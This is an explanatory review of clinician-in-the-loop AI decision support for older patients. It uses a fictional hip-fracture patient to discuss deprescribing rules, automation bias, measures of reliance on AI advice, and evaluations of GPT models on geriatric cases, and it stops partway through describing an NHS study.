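# Clinician-in-the-Loop AI in Geriatric Care: Design, Evidence and the Risk of Over-Reliance

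## Decisions about older patients and the clinician's place in the loop

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice, a warning or a risk estimate about a particular patient. For older patients, it can flag medicines that may do more harm than good, estimate a patient's risk of confusion after an operation, or suggest where a patient should go after hospital. The decision normally stays with a doctor, nurse or pharmacist, who must judge the output before it affects the patient. This arrangement is called "clinician in the loop", and Bharija, Khan and Pavon call for it on behalf of the American Geriatrics Society in *Generative AI in the care of older adults* (2026).

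The software helps the patient only if the clinician acts on its advice when it is right, and the clinician can protect the patient from its errors only by noticing them. How often clinicians do both depends a good deal on the decision, what they can see, and who they are.

### An invented patient

Mrs Doyle is a fictional patient of a kind most hospital doctors would recognise. She is 84, lives alone, and has mild dementia, high blood pressure and atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke). She takes eleven medicines and has broken her hip in a fall in her kitchen. Her team must decide which medicines to stop, how to prevent delirium, and where she goes after hospital.

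Multimorbidity means having several chronic illnesses at once. *Potentially Inappropriate Prescribing Identified Using STOPP/START Version 3 in Geriatric Patients* cites the World Health Organization's threshold of two. Frailty, which is distinct from both multimorbidity and old age, is a reduced physical reserve. An infection or a new tablet that a sturdier person would tolerate can put a frail person in bed for weeks. Aro, Wojszel and colleagues (2026), in *A Narrative Review of Medication Optimisation in Older Adults with Polypharmacy*, describe two ways of identifying frailty. One is to look for signs such as unintended weight loss, exhaustion, weakness and slow walking, and the other is to count health deficits of many kinds.

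Eleven medicines is a lot, but not extraordinary. Aro and colleagues give five or more as the common definition of polypharmacy and ten or more as "excessive" polypharmacy. They cite Polish data from 2019 in which 55% of people aged 80 and over had received at least five prescription medicines within six months. The count alone doesn't show whether the prescribing is appropriate, since there might be a good reason for each of the eleven.

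Mrs Doyle's dementia drug, a cholinesterase inhibitor, gave her an urgent need to urinate, and a doctor who mistook this for a new condition added a bladder drug. *Adverse Drug Reaction Trajectories in Older Adults* lists this pair of drugs as an example of a prescribing cascade, in which one medicine treats the side effect of another. The bladder drug is an anticholinergic, a class that can worsen cognition and raise the risk of delirium, so it may be aggravating her dementia.

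Taking Mrs Doyle off the medicine would be deprescribing, the planned, supervised reduction or stopping of medicines whose harms may outweigh their benefits. The team chooses a medicine, weighs its benefits against its harms, agrees a plan with Mrs Doyle or her family, tapers the dose where necessary and watches for withdrawal effects or returning symptoms. Some decisions are difficult, such as whether to stop her anticoagulant, which lowers her risk of stroke but raises her risk of bleeding. Aro and colleagues point out that the same treatment may be right for one patient with atrial fibrillation but need rethinking in another who keeps falling or is very frail.

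Delirium is sudden confusion in which patients cannot hold their attention or take in their surroundings properly, and they may be much better or worse a few hours later. Dementia is a slow, lasting loss of mental ability. Many patients have both, and Han and Bai (2026), in *Sarcopenia and cognitive impairment after hip fracture in older adults*, advise staff to establish whether there is an acute change and what the patient was like before. Agitated delirium is hard to miss, but staff on a busy ward can easily mistake the quiet form for tiredness. *Translation, Cultural Adaptation, and Validation of the Greek Version* links this form to lethargy and reduced responsiveness.

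Mrs Doyle's risk of delirium is high. In *Delirium on presentation with a hip fracture is associated with adverse outcomes*, a study of 18,040 patients in the Scottish national registry, 21% of those screened on arrival had a score suggesting delirium. After adjustment for other differences, those patients had a little over twice the odds of dying in hospital and roughly a quarter of the odds of returning home within 30 days. Her dementia adds to the risk. *CSF neurofilament light chain concentration in patients with delirium following hip fracture* covers 496 patients with an average age of 81, and 191 of the 221 with dementia (86%) also had delirium. *Management and optimisation in the preoperative phase for patients* gives estimates for hip fracture in general of 15% to more than 50%, depending on the patients, the diagnostic criteria and when staff check.

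Delirium prevention is mostly routine care. Han and Bai list orientation, family contact, glasses and hearing aids, protected sleep, fluids, early movement and avoiding unnecessary drugs that provoke delirium. The medicine review is therefore already part of prevention. A patient too confused to take part in rehabilitation also has fewer discharge options.

In *Supporting SURgery with GEriatric Co-Management and AI (SURGE-Ahead)*, Leinert, Fotteler and colleagues (2023) list the main places patients can go next in the German state of Baden-Württemberg: another acute ward, several types of inpatient or outpatient rehabilitation, day care, a nursing home, or their own home with or without help. They add that staff who do not know the options can send patients to the wrong place.

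The established method for all of this is the comprehensive geriatric assessment, a structured team review of an older person's health, function, cognition, mood and circumstances. Leinert and colleagues report that patients who have had one are more likely to survive and less likely to end up in an institution. But it needs a team, and Lietzen, Jensen and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting geriatric thinking and management*, note its limited uptake outside geriatrics. They adapted a simpler aid for Danish use, the Geriatrics 5Ms, which Canadian and American specialists developed in 2017, as *Ascertaining Whether an Intelligent Voice Assistant Can Meet Older Adults’ Health-Related Needs* recounts. For Mrs Doyle the five come out like this:

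- Mind: her dementia, her risk of delirium, her mood.
- Mobility: whether she walks again, and how to keep her from falling.
- Medications: the eleven.
- Multicomplexity: how her illnesses and living alone act on one another.
- What matters most: getting back to her own kitchen.

Software is likely to have the least information about a patient's life at home. *Leveraging AI to Advance Age-Friendly Care in the Veterans Health Administration* (Smilovich, Kalsy and colleagues, 2026) describes a template in which staff of that American health system can record a patient's priorities. If nobody has filled it in, the record system cannot easily find them elsewhere in the chart.

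### Rules, risk scores and language models

Decision support for older people's medicines has traditionally used fixed rules written by experts. The STOPP/START criteria are a leading European example. STOPP lists medicines that doctors often wrongly prescribe to older people, and START lists those that doctors often wrongly withhold. *STOPP/START criteria for potentially inappropriate prescribing in older people* (O'Mahony, Cherubini and colleagues, 2023) presents the third version, which has 133 STOPP and 57 START criteria. A panel of 11 physicians from eight countries agreed on them over several rounds of voting.

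In *Improving usability of the STOPP/START version 3 criteria*, Dalleur, Sibille and colleagues (2025) highlight a new rule against taking a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative, for two weeks or more for sleep problems. Mrs Doyle has taken one for years, so that rule applies. Another new rule covers preventive statins in patients who are at least 85, frail and expected to live less than three years. Mrs Doyle takes a statin too, but she is 84, so the rule does not apply to her whatever her prognosis. The great merit of fixed rules is that anyone can look up why a warning did or didn't appear, but their cut-offs exclude patients who narrowly miss them.

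A clinician can hardly check 190 criteria by hand. Benzodiazepines alone appear in three separate sections of the list, and Dalleur and colleagues say that most clinicians still lack reliable software for checking the criteria. Where the software exists, clinicians still need to judge which recommendations are relevant to the patient. O’Mahony and colleagues cite an analysis of OPERAM, a multicentre trial that used software built on the previous version of the list, in which clinicians judged over half of the recommendations not clinically relevant to the individual patient.

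To produce a learned risk score, a program uses data on earlier patients to find which combinations of diagnoses, laboratory values, prescriptions and other factors tended to precede an event such as a fall or delirium. It then calculates a probability for the new patient. The same method can produce a proposal instead of a percentage. SURGE-Ahead, a project described by Leinert and colleagues, set out to build a "digital geriatrician" for surgical wards in Ulm. One component is a learned model that suggests a discharge destination. The team planned to display the model's uncertainty beside each suggestion, together with the facts that most influenced the suggestion.

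Such a model needs examples of right answers to learn from, and no definitive set exists for discharge decisions. The SURGE-Ahead protocol names two possible sources, a geriatrician's recommendation before discharge and follow-up data on how well the arrangement worked. A model trained on the geriatrician's recommendations can at best reproduce them, including their mistakes. Follow-up data would be closer to what Mrs Doyle cares about, but they show only how patients fared where they went, not how they would have fared elsewhere. *Clinical Decision Support Tools in Older Adults When Considering Disposition Decisions* (2026), a scoping review, calls the validation of other tools of this type unclear.

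A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on text that answers in free text, as ChatGPT does. LLMs are attractive in geriatrics because they can read clinical notes, which contain much of the relevant information. Smilovich and colleagues propose that an LLM search a veteran's record and messages and compile a summary card on medication, mentation, mobility and what matters to the veteran, with links to the sources and alerts about gaps. They have no results yet. One target they suggest is for the software to detect at least 90% of the notes that contain a relevant signal. Software that met this target could still miss one in ten of those notes, and a clinician who read only the card could not tell which ones were missed.

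### Where the clinician can stand

"In the loop" covers several different positions. The terms come mostly from general research on AI-assisted decisions and from hospital informatics, but they apply to geriatrics without much trouble. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) separates AI as adviser, AI as peer and AI as decision-maker under human supervision. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* makes a similar distinction for hospitals. With a human in the loop, staff review an output and decide whether to use it; with a human *on* the loop, the software acts first and staff check afterwards. For Mrs Doyle's team, five positions are worth distinguishing.

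| Position | What the clinician sees | What the clinician can change | What stays invisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding before seeing the advice | The patient and her record, then the software's answer | The provisional decision | Facts missing from both the record and the clinician's own assessment |
| Reviewing a recommendation | "Inpatient rehabilitation", perhaps with reasons and a degree of certainty | The recommendation: accept, edit or reject | Options the software did not propose, and what the clinician would have thought unprompted |
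| Receiving an alert | A warning about one prescription | That prescription | Every problem for which no alert exists |
| Assessing ranked patients | A list with the highest estimated risks at the top | The care of the patients whom there is time to see | Patients near the bottom, including any whom the software has misjudged |
| Vetoing an action under way | A notice that the software has, for instance, sent a referral | The action, if there is still time | Cases that the software did not pass on for checking |

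Only a clinician who decides before seeing the AI's advice can compare it with an opinion it has not influenced. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) summarises experiments from outside geriatrics in which deciding first reduced reliance on wrong advice, but also made experts less likely to use advice that was more accurate than their own judgement.

According to Smilovich and colleagues, the Veterans Health Administration's record system warns of interactions between medicines, but warnings about medicines that clash with a disease, such as an anticholinergic in a patient with cognitive impairment, are not standard. Mrs Doyle's bladder drug is one such case, so a clinician there could renew it without seeing any warning. Adding more alerts would fill the gap but lead to alert fatigue, in which people who see too many warnings stop reading them.

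Aro and colleagues consider ranking patients a central part of AI's most plausible near-term role in older people's medicines, because no health service could keep up a full review of everyone with polypharmacy. This seems right about staffing, but it means that the ranking affects who gets a review before any clinician is involved. A patient ranked near the bottom goes without a review even though no clinician has decided against one. Aro and colleagues also propose a chain in which fixed rules screen patients, AI ranks them, a pharmacist reviews their medicines and a geriatric team makes the final judgement. They say that nobody has tested this chain. An error in the ranking would limit which patients the pharmacist and the geriatric team see.

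A veto is most useful when the action is easy to undo. *Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare* recommends that hospitals decide how freely software can act based on clinical risk and reversibility, giving it more freedom to draft documents and requiring human approval for critical decisions. Mrs Doyle's move to a nursing home would call for human approval, particularly once her family has given up her flat and the move is harder to reverse.

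### Automation bias and its two errors

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice without checking it enough, even when other evidence contradicts it. *The EU AI Act*, a 2026 compliance guide for healthcare facilities, defines it similarly and distinguishes it from confirmation bias, in which a clinician favours the AI's conclusion because it matches their own first impression.

An error of commission is acting on wrong advice. Suppose Mrs Doyle had a stroke two years ago, recorded only in a scanned letter that the software cannot access. The software recommends stopping her anticoagulant because she falls. The doctor has read the letter but follows the recommendation anyway. An error of omission is missing a problem because the software did not flag it, as when the bladder drug triggers no alert and nobody thinks to check it.

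Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring right advice. A doctor who dismisses a correct warning about Mrs Doyle's sleeping tablet, after dismissing forty others that morning, is under-relying. If over half of the recommendations are irrelevant, as in the OPERAM analysis, a doctor who follows every one is over-relying, while a doctor who rejects half may be making the right decisions. Researchers therefore cannot identify over-reliance or under-reliance from acceptance rates alone; they also need to know which advice was right.

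### Who the clinician is

A geriatrician might well spot the bladder drug unaided, and in some hospitals Mrs Doyle would see one soon after arriving. *Real-world evidence of the impact of polypharmacy on mortality and recovery* describes a Spanish hospital where a geriatrician and a trauma surgeon both see each hip-fracture patient aged 70 or over within 24 hours, pharmacists review the medicines patients take at home, and the doctors decide on discharge together.

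An older patient might never see a geriatrician. Smilovich and colleagues estimate that about 30% of Americans aged 65 and over could benefit from a geriatrician's care, and describe trained geriatricians as scarce. Leinert and colleagues report that in Baden-Württemberg, fewer than 5% of the patients whom a screening test identified as geriatric received a geriatric assessment in general practice, and only 38% of those with a broken femur got specialised geriatric rehabilitation. Of the three Ulm surgical departments in the project, only trauma surgery had regular geriatric support. According to *Frailty and Hip Fracture in Portugal*, Portugal does not recognise geriatrics as a medical specialty.

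So the person in the loop is often an orthopaedic surgeon, a ward nurse or a general practitioner. Projects like SURGE-Ahead give surgeons a "digital geriatrician" because a real one isn't available, but without a geriatrician, surgeons are also less able to tell when the system is wrong. Under the compliance guide, overseers should recognise unreliable outputs and have the authority and technical means to intervene. A surgeon has the authority, but may not recognise that a plausible discharge plan is a bad one for a frail woman with dementia.

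Without SURGE-Ahead, many of these wards would realistically have no geriatric advice. Mrs Doyle could still be better off with a surgeon who imperfectly checks mostly good advice than with one working alone. That depends on how good the advice is and how many of its mistakes a non-specialist fails to catch.

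## Why a human check can fail

Research on how people miss a machine's mistakes began in aviation and later extended to medicine. None of the theory below comes from the care of older patients, so applying it to someone like Mrs Doyle is an inference, though a fairly safe one in places.

### Attention, and what else goes wrong

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed studies of complacency and automation bias, which psychologists used to treat as separate subjects, and concluded that the two overlap, with attention playing the central part. Complacency occurs when the user of a reliable system stops monitoring it closely. It sets in when people have several things to do at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Automation bias is a fault in decision-making that produces errors of omission and commission.

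Throughout the day, a ward doctor chooses between rechecking the software's recommendations and moving on to the next patient. If the software has been right all week, moving on is often the better use of ten minutes. But she will also skip the check when a recommendation is wrong, because nothing on the screen looks different.

The review found that over-reliance affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals. It also found that practice alone does not cure complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. A hospital's online course or reminder to "use clinical judgement" will therefore probably do little to reduce over-reliance.

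Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt brought the study of automation bias into clinical decision support with a 2012 review. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article in the patient-safety trade press, cites it alongside older studies for the finding that users are less prone to automation bias when they are confident in their own decisions. But confident users are not always competent. A surgeon who is unsure about frail patients would be easily led by wrong advice, while an overconfident one would dismiss good advice. The same article cites a 2007 study in which people questioned automation less once they perceived it as reliable at least 70% of the time. The figure is secondhand and surely varies by task, but it suggests that a system need not be very reliable for its users to become less vigilant.

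*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) points out that a learned model may be used on a patient unlike those in its training data and still give a confident, wrong answer. A busy clinician who has found the model reliable then has no cue to look harder. Automation bias is also reportedly strongest when the software classes a case as normal, which is a problem for any tool that can rate a patient as at low risk of delirium.

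A human check can also fail because the clinician lacks the relevant knowledge. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) notes that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic failure about as much as cognitive biases do, and that attempts to correct the biases alone have had inconsistent results. (It is also disputed whether automation bias has much to do with automation, since wrong advice from a human expert can mislead doctors too.) An orthopaedic surgeon could give Mrs Doyle's medicine list his full attention and still not see that her bladder drug is treating a side effect of her dementia drug. More time would help him only if he used it to ask someone or look it up.

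### Measuring uptake and resistance

Acceptance rates cannot separate good reliance from bad. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposes two measures that can. Participants first answer alone, then see the AI's advice, then give a final answer. The measures use only cases where the first answer and the advice differ and one of them is right.

- Uptake of correct advice: among cases where the person was wrong and the AI right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer. Schemmer and colleagues call this relative AI reliance, or RAIR.
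- Resistance to wrong advice: among cases where the person was right and the AI wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer. Their name for it is relative self-reliance, or RSR.

A person who accepts all of the AI's advice has an uptake of 100% and a resistance of zero, while a person who ignores it all has the reverse. The ideal is 100% on both, but Schemmer and colleagues expect nobody to reach it in practice because some AI errors follow no pattern that a person could learn to recognise.

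In a test of the measures, 200 crowd workers had to decide whether hotel reviews were fake. Workers who saw the AI's verdict without any explanation had an uptake of 30% and a resistance of 72%, so their main failing was under-reliance. Judging hotel reviews is very different from caring for geriatric patients, and these figures shouldn't be expected to hold there. The method can be used in other settings, but the terminology varies. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a survey of such measures, compares the competing schemes. When a person who was wrong follows an AI that was right, the result is labelled "correct AI reliance" in one scheme and "beneficial over-reliance" in another.

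Schemmer and colleagues exclude cases in which the person and the AI agree from the start, because an unchanged answer doesn't show whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgement. That is reasonable for measurement, but it leaves out shared errors, which matter for safety. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of AI advice on questions with no single correct answer, cites earlier evidence that people scrutinise an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion. If the surgeon and the software both favour a nursing home for Mrs Doyle and both are wrong, neither measure will detect the error.

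### From the two rates to accuracy

The number of decisions that end up right depends on the two rates and on how often the clinician and the AI make different mistakes.

Take any 100 decisions and sort them into four piles: both right, only the AI right, only the clinician right, both wrong. Working alone, the clinician gets the first and third piles right. Advice adds the part of the second pile that she takes up, and it removes the part of the third pile that she gives away. So:

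*accuracy with AI = accuracy alone + (share where only the AI is right × uptake) − (share where only the clinician is right × (1 − resistance))*

This assumes that clinicians never change an answer the AI agrees with, and that when both are wrong, the discussion on the screen does not lead the clinician to the right answer. The first assumption is not quite true. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports both rates for physicians answering dermatology questions, and its counts imply that the AI agreed with 6 of the 23 right answers those physicians abandoned. The second assumption held in that study, because the physicians corrected a mistake only when the AI had the right answer.

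The numbers below are invented, though those in the first column are roughly similar to those found in dermatology. The clinician has an uptake of 0.64 and a resistance of 0.65 in both columns, and only the patients differ. The second column might represent very frail people with dementia, assessed by a model trained mostly on fitter people.

| Out of 100 decisions | Patients the AI fits well | Patients the AI fits badly |
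|---|---|---|
| Both right | 63 | 50 |
| Only the AI right | 23 | 10 |
| Only the clinician right | 7 | 20 |
| Both wrong | 7 | 20 |
| **Clinician alone** | 70 | 70 |
| **AI alone** | 86 | 60 |
| **Clinician with AI** | 82.3 | 69.4 |

In the first group the clinician corrects 23 × 0.64 = 14.7 of her mistakes and spoils 7 × 0.35 = 2.5 of her right answers, a gain of about 12. In the second she corrects 6.4 and spoils 7, a loss of 0.6. She responds to the AI's advice in the same way in both groups, but the second has fewer cases where the AI is right and she is wrong, and more where the AI is wrong and she is right.

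If nine patients in ten belong to the first group, overall accuracy rises from 70% to 81%, and the software looks like a clear success in a study that reports only this average. It does improve decisions overall, but the badly fitted patients get no benefit from it, and among them it turns right decisions into wrong ones nearly three times as often as in the first group. If these patients are also the frailest on the ward, they may be the least able to survive such an error.

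With these habits, advice helps as long as the cases where only the AI is right number more than about 55% (0.35 ÷ 0.64) of those where only the clinician is right. An AI somewhat less accurate than the clinician can therefore still improve her decisions if it errs on different cases. The formula also treats all errors as equally harmful. In the first group, the clinician corrects six decisions for each one she spoils, so the net benefit would vanish if a spoiled decision did six times as much harm as a corrected one prevented. That could happen if most corrections were minor changes to tablets and the spoiled decisions involved strokes.

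### What makes advice checkable

A clinician can raise both rates at once only if she can tell right advice from wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that this depends mainly on how easily she can verify the answer, and that explanations help only so far as they make verification easier. The paper uses the example of a maze. If the AI's answer is only that a route to the exit exists, the user must solve the maze herself or take the answer on trust. If the AI draws the route, she can check it in a few seconds by tracing it with her finger, without knowing how the AI found it.

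Fok and Weld tested whether explanations help when they let people verify an AI's answer. They sorted 29 published experimental comparisons by whether the explanation made this possible. It did in five, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. Only three of the other 24 showed such a result, and in those three the AI's answer and stated confidence also produced it without an explanation. However, Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves after the results were published, and knowing that an explanation had worked may have made them more likely to judge it verifiable. Only one of the 29 comparisons involved a clinical decision, on sepsis treatment, and it did not show the person and the AI doing better together than either alone.

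Most of the failures involved explanations that list the factors behind an answer, such as age, diagnosis and walking speed. These explanations describe how the model reached its answer but do not show that the answer is right. Users may be reassured by plausible reasons when the model is wrong, or reject good advice because the reasons look silly. SURGE-Ahead planned to include explanations of this type with its discharge suggestions.

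The maze is closer to discharge planning if it has three exits and the user wants the nearest one. Drawing the route to one exit proves that the route exists, but not that it is the shortest. Fok and Weld conjecture that the user would need to see the best route to each exit. By the same reasoning, a surgeon who sees good arguments only for inpatient rehabilitation cannot tell whether it is better for Mrs Doyle than going home with help. He would need to see the case for each option in a form that lets him compare them.

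Sánchez offers a similar explanation for why AI has helped doctors more with finding tumours and polyps than with reasoning about whole cases. A doctor can easily inspect a region that the software has marked, whereas checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Sánchez calls this a hypothesis because no trial in the review tested it.

A three-minute check is easier to fit into a weekly medication review than into the end of a shift with four admissions waiting. Checking also seems less worthwhile when errors are rare. If one recommendation in a hundred is wrong and each check takes three minutes, a doctor spends five hours checking for every error she has a chance to find, and she might still miss it. Improving the software to one error in two hundred would double that to ten hours. As a system gets better, any one clinician therefore has less reason to keep checking.

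A human check can also fail for lack of feedback. People learn from experience how far to rely on a tool, but that experience is informative only if they find out when the tool was wrong. An undiscovered mistake seems like a success, and even frequent mistakes can escape notice when each clinician sees only a few. Sánchez describes the Epic Sepsis Model, an alert for life-threatening infection used at hundreds of American hospitals. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors who saw the alerts one patient at a time could not have worked this out.

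### How checkable are geriatric decisions?

Some geriatric decisions are easier to check than others. The one about Mrs Doyle's sleeping tablet is among the easiest in medicine, because the doctor can check the STOPP rule against her drug chart in under a minute. Deciding whether to taper the tablet this week, when she faces an operation and possible delirium, is harder, but the doctor can at least see the software's reasoning.

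A delirium risk score is harder to check. Staff can test Mrs Doyle's attention the next morning, but a score of 30% is compatible with her either becoming confused or staying lucid, so they can learn almost nothing from one patient about whether the score was right. Checking it would require someone whose job is to compare scores with outcomes across many patients.

Feedback hardly works at all for her anticoagulant. If the team stops it and she has a stroke nine months later, she may well be in another hospital, under doctors who never saw the recommendation. The stroke also would not show that the advice was bad. Fok and Weld make this point with two identical loan applicants, one of whom repays while the other defaults. A lender who treated them alike made the same decision twice, despite the different outcomes. Similarly, some patients in Mrs Doyle's position will bleed on the drug and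 others will have strokes without it, so a clinician who judged the advice by the last case she happened to hear about would be relying on chance.

Discharge decisions can also have several acceptable answers. Two good geriatricians might disagree over whether a patient should go to inpatient rehabilitation or straight home with carers, and both could defend their choice. Uptake and resistance then cannot be measured reliably, since both depend on knowing the right answer. Researchers can ask a panel to vote, but "wrong" will then mean "not what the panel preferred", and a clinician who has a good reason to reject AI advice that matches the panel's choice will be counted as under-reliant. This weakens any study that reports a single accuracy figure for such decisions.

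The clinician can still check the software's advice against information it lacks. For example, the software might propose a nursing home because Mrs Doyle lives alone and has dementia. If she tells the clinician that she would accept a fair risk of another fall to be back in her own kitchen, that short conversation has exposed a flaw that no display of influential factors would reveal. Sánchez suggests that clinicians can draw out such goals while software works only from what somebody has entered, and again notes that the idea is untested. It seems plausible, but the conversation has to happen. Patients with delirium may not be able to hold it, and a relative's account of their wishes is not always reliable.

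A human check can also fail when a relevant fact is missing from the record. If the AI advises stopping Mrs Doyle's anticoagulant, a doctor who has read the scanned letter about her earlier stroke can catch the error without extra work, but one who hasn't will see a recommendation that fits every fact on the screen. The check therefore works best when the clinician already knows the patient, but many older patients on surgical wards meet a new doctor every few days.

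Geriatric decisions mostly lack quick feedback, and the biggest ones have no agreed right answer. But clinicians can often get independent evidence easily from the patient. No study seems to have measured how much this helps.

### When deference is reasonable

In the worked example, checking lowers accuracy among the patients whom the AI fits well. The clinician with the AI gets 82 of these decisions right, while the AI alone gets 86, so she would do better to accept all its recommendations for this group. When she overrides one, she is more likely than not to make the decision worse.

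Fok and Weld propose judging reliance by the person's strategy, and think it misguided to judge it by how each case turns out. In their view, a person relies appropriately if she follows whichever she has reason to expect will do better, herself or the AI. Someone who is right 60% of the time and unsure of her answer should follow an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, and she has not over-relied if the AI turns out to be wrong. Schemmer and colleagues agree for the special case in which all the AI's errors are random and undetectable. The best policy is then always to follow the AI if it does better on average than the person, and never to follow it if it does worse.

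The case against relying on a human check is strongest when the clinician lacks relevant expertise. A surgeon without geriatric training is the user most likely to be less accurate than a decent system, and so may do more harm by overriding its recommendations than by accepting them. Anyone who wants the surgeon's review as a safeguard should have some evidence that it reduces harm.

But to justify deference, someone must have compared the AI with clinicians like this surgeon, on patients like Mrs Doyle, as well as shown that it is accurate overall. An overall accuracy of 81% or 86% is a poor guide to results for the badly fitted patients in the table's second column. For them, accepting all the AI's output would cut accuracy from 70% to 60%, while the clinician's imperfect checking keeps the loss below one percentage point. With these invented numbers, blanket deference is more accurate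 on average than checking until badly fitted patients make up about 28% of the total. Even below that level, it is less accurate for the badly fitted group, and a hospital might reasonably reject it if the extra errors fall on people with dementia.

Deferring to the software also makes sense only if the clinician has no relevant information that the software lacks. Fok and Weld compare a good user to a photographer who leaves the camera on automatic exposure except in snow, where she has learned that it gets the exposure wrong. A clinician could likewise accept most medication warnings and override one only when she has read a letter the software could not, or has heard the patient's wishes. She has to recognise these exceptions, which is easier if someone has told her where the software tends to fail.

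On these terms, a hospital could reasonably let a surgeon follow a well-tested warning about a sleeping tablet without much thought. Deference is harder to justify for a move to a nursing home, because the move is hard to reverse and the right answer depends on Mrs Doyle's wishes. If a hospital does let surgeons defer to the AI, it should stop counting their signatures as a safety check. Someone else then has to look for errors across hundreds of patients, which nobody did with the sepsis alert until it was in routine use.

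## Tests of AI advice on geriatric cases

Researchers have looked for errors in AI advice by giving AI systems real or invented cases, mostly of older patients, and asking specialists to mark the output. Nobody used the advice to treat a patient, so these studies describe the errors a clinician would face but don't test whether clinicians would catch them.

### Seven invented patients

Cassar, Galea and Ferry (2026), in *Evaluating the Clinical Decision-Making Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence in Common Geriatric Syndromes*, gave seven short cases to GPT-5, then the free model behind ChatGPT. They told it to follow British guidelines and kept one answer per case. Five consultant geriatricians scored each answer from 0 (poor) to 2 (excellent) in five domains, for a maximum of 70 points per domain. Clarity scored highest (66), followed by safety (63), guideline alignment (61), accuracy (59)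 and completeness (55). The table gives each case's total score and the faults the geriatricians named.

| Case | Score out of 50 | Wrong or doubtful | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance care planning | 48 | | Lasting power of attorney |
| Falls | 46 | Tamsulosin, a prostate drug, may sedate, so lower the dose (it has only one) | A team assessment of safety at home |
| Polypharmacy | 45 | Paracetamol may cause confusion when taken with the sleeping drug zolpidem | Blood pressure on standing |
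| Dementia | 44 | | Alcohol misuse; a history of slow heart rhythms, before starting a cholinesterase inhibitor |
| Delirium | 42 | | The 4AT, a quick bedside test; urinary retention and alcohol withdrawal as causes |
| Frailty | 41 | | The Clinical Frailty Scale; risk of falls; part of the nutritional work-up |
| Urinary incontinence | 38 | Too much emphasis on pseudoephedrine | Incontinence from poor mobility or cognition; the drug duloxetine |

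These marks are good, but clearly written answers with gaps are awkward to check. High-scoring answers can also contain mistakes. The polypharmacy answer got 8 out of 10 for accuracy and 9 for safety despite the error about paracetamol.

The geriatricians' reported agreement was high overall, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.969, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Within single domains, alpha was lower, ranging from 0.689 for accuracy to 0.844 for completeness. Cassar and colleagues also mention a consensus discussion. If the raters adjusted their scores after it, these figures overstate how far they agreed independently.

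Short cases like these leave out much of what makes geriatrics difficult. Each one centres on a single syndrome and supplies the facts that point to it, whereas on a ward, picking those facts out of the record is a large part of the work. The delirium patient is agitated and was mentally clear on admission, so the case doesn't test whether GPT-5 can recognise the quiet form of delirium or delirium on top of dementia. None of the seven cases includes what the patient wants from treatment, so GPT-5 could hardly be marked down for ignoring it. GPT-5 answered each case only once, so the study can't show whether it would make the same mistakes again.

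*ChatGPT's Attitude, Knowledge, and Clinical Application in Geriatrics Practice and Education* (Cheng, 2025), an earlier study now mainly of historical interest, tested GPT-3.5 for prejudice against older people with a 16-statement questionnaire. ChatGPT's average score of 2.7 out of 5, compared with 3.7 for medical trainees, probably doesn't indicate ageism, because ChatGPT agreed more than the trainees with the positive statements (4.1 against 3.7) and less with the negative ones (1.8 against 2.8). Averaging all the answers without reversing the scores for the negative statements gives 2.7, while reversing them gives about 4.2.

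ChatGPT scored about 14 on a knowledge test with a range of −18 to +18. Trainees in the original studies averaged 11.3, though geriatrics fellows in a later one reached 17.5. Cheng also gave ChatGPT the case of an 85-year-old who, like Mrs Doyle, takes eleven medicines. It found five of six interactions between drugs but missed five of eight between a drug and a disease, the kind of problem Mrs Doyle's bladder drug poses. Cheng, the only judge, also found two hallucinations (plausible but false statements).

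### Medicine reviews on real records

Few researchers have tested AI advice on older people's actual medicine lists. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Medication Management for Older Adults* (Das, Rony and colleagues, 2026) covers 29 studies up to March 2025, most of which concern reminders, reading labels or predicting risk.

Socrates, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Deprescribing Opportunities With Large Language Models in Older Adults*, tested GPT-4o on the records of 92 patients aged 65 and over from an American emergency department, who had 626 medicines between them. For each medicine, GPT-4o first picked out the relevant criteria from STOPP and two American lists, then used the patient's record to decide whether a criterion applied and the medicine should be stopped.

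The AI was good at identifying relevant criteria. When it disagreed with senior medical students about which criteria were relevant, emergency physicians judged the AI right 80% of the time and the students right 60% of the time. It was poor at applying the criteria. Only 47% of its recommendations to stop a medicine were correct, and it missed about a quarter of the medicines that should have been stopped. It recommended stopping 11.6% of all the medicines, compared with 1.9% for the students. In one case it suggested stopping an anticoagulant in a patient who had recently had a blood clot. In another, it had no current blood results but advised against a diuretic because the patient had kidney disease, which the criterion doesn't mention.

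Socrates and colleagues also tried having the model pass its least certain cases to a human. This helped only a little, because GPT-4o's confidence in a recommendation never fell below 54.5%, even when the recommendation was wrong.

*A scoping review on generative AI and large language models* describes a test of GPT-4 on deprescribing benzodiazepines. The model and a human expert agreed in 75% to 91% of cases, depending on the criterion, but two judges who say "no" most of the time will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was at most 0.35. For prolonged use, which is the problem with Mrs Doyle's sleeping tablet, it was 0.09, too low to distinguish from chance.

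The most detailed account of errors comes from British general practice. Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, ran gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, on the records of 277 adults. The sample included younger patients, and the researchers chose many of the 277 because their prescribing was complex or risky. The records contained coded entries but no doctors' notes. One clinician with expertise in medication safety assessed every output.

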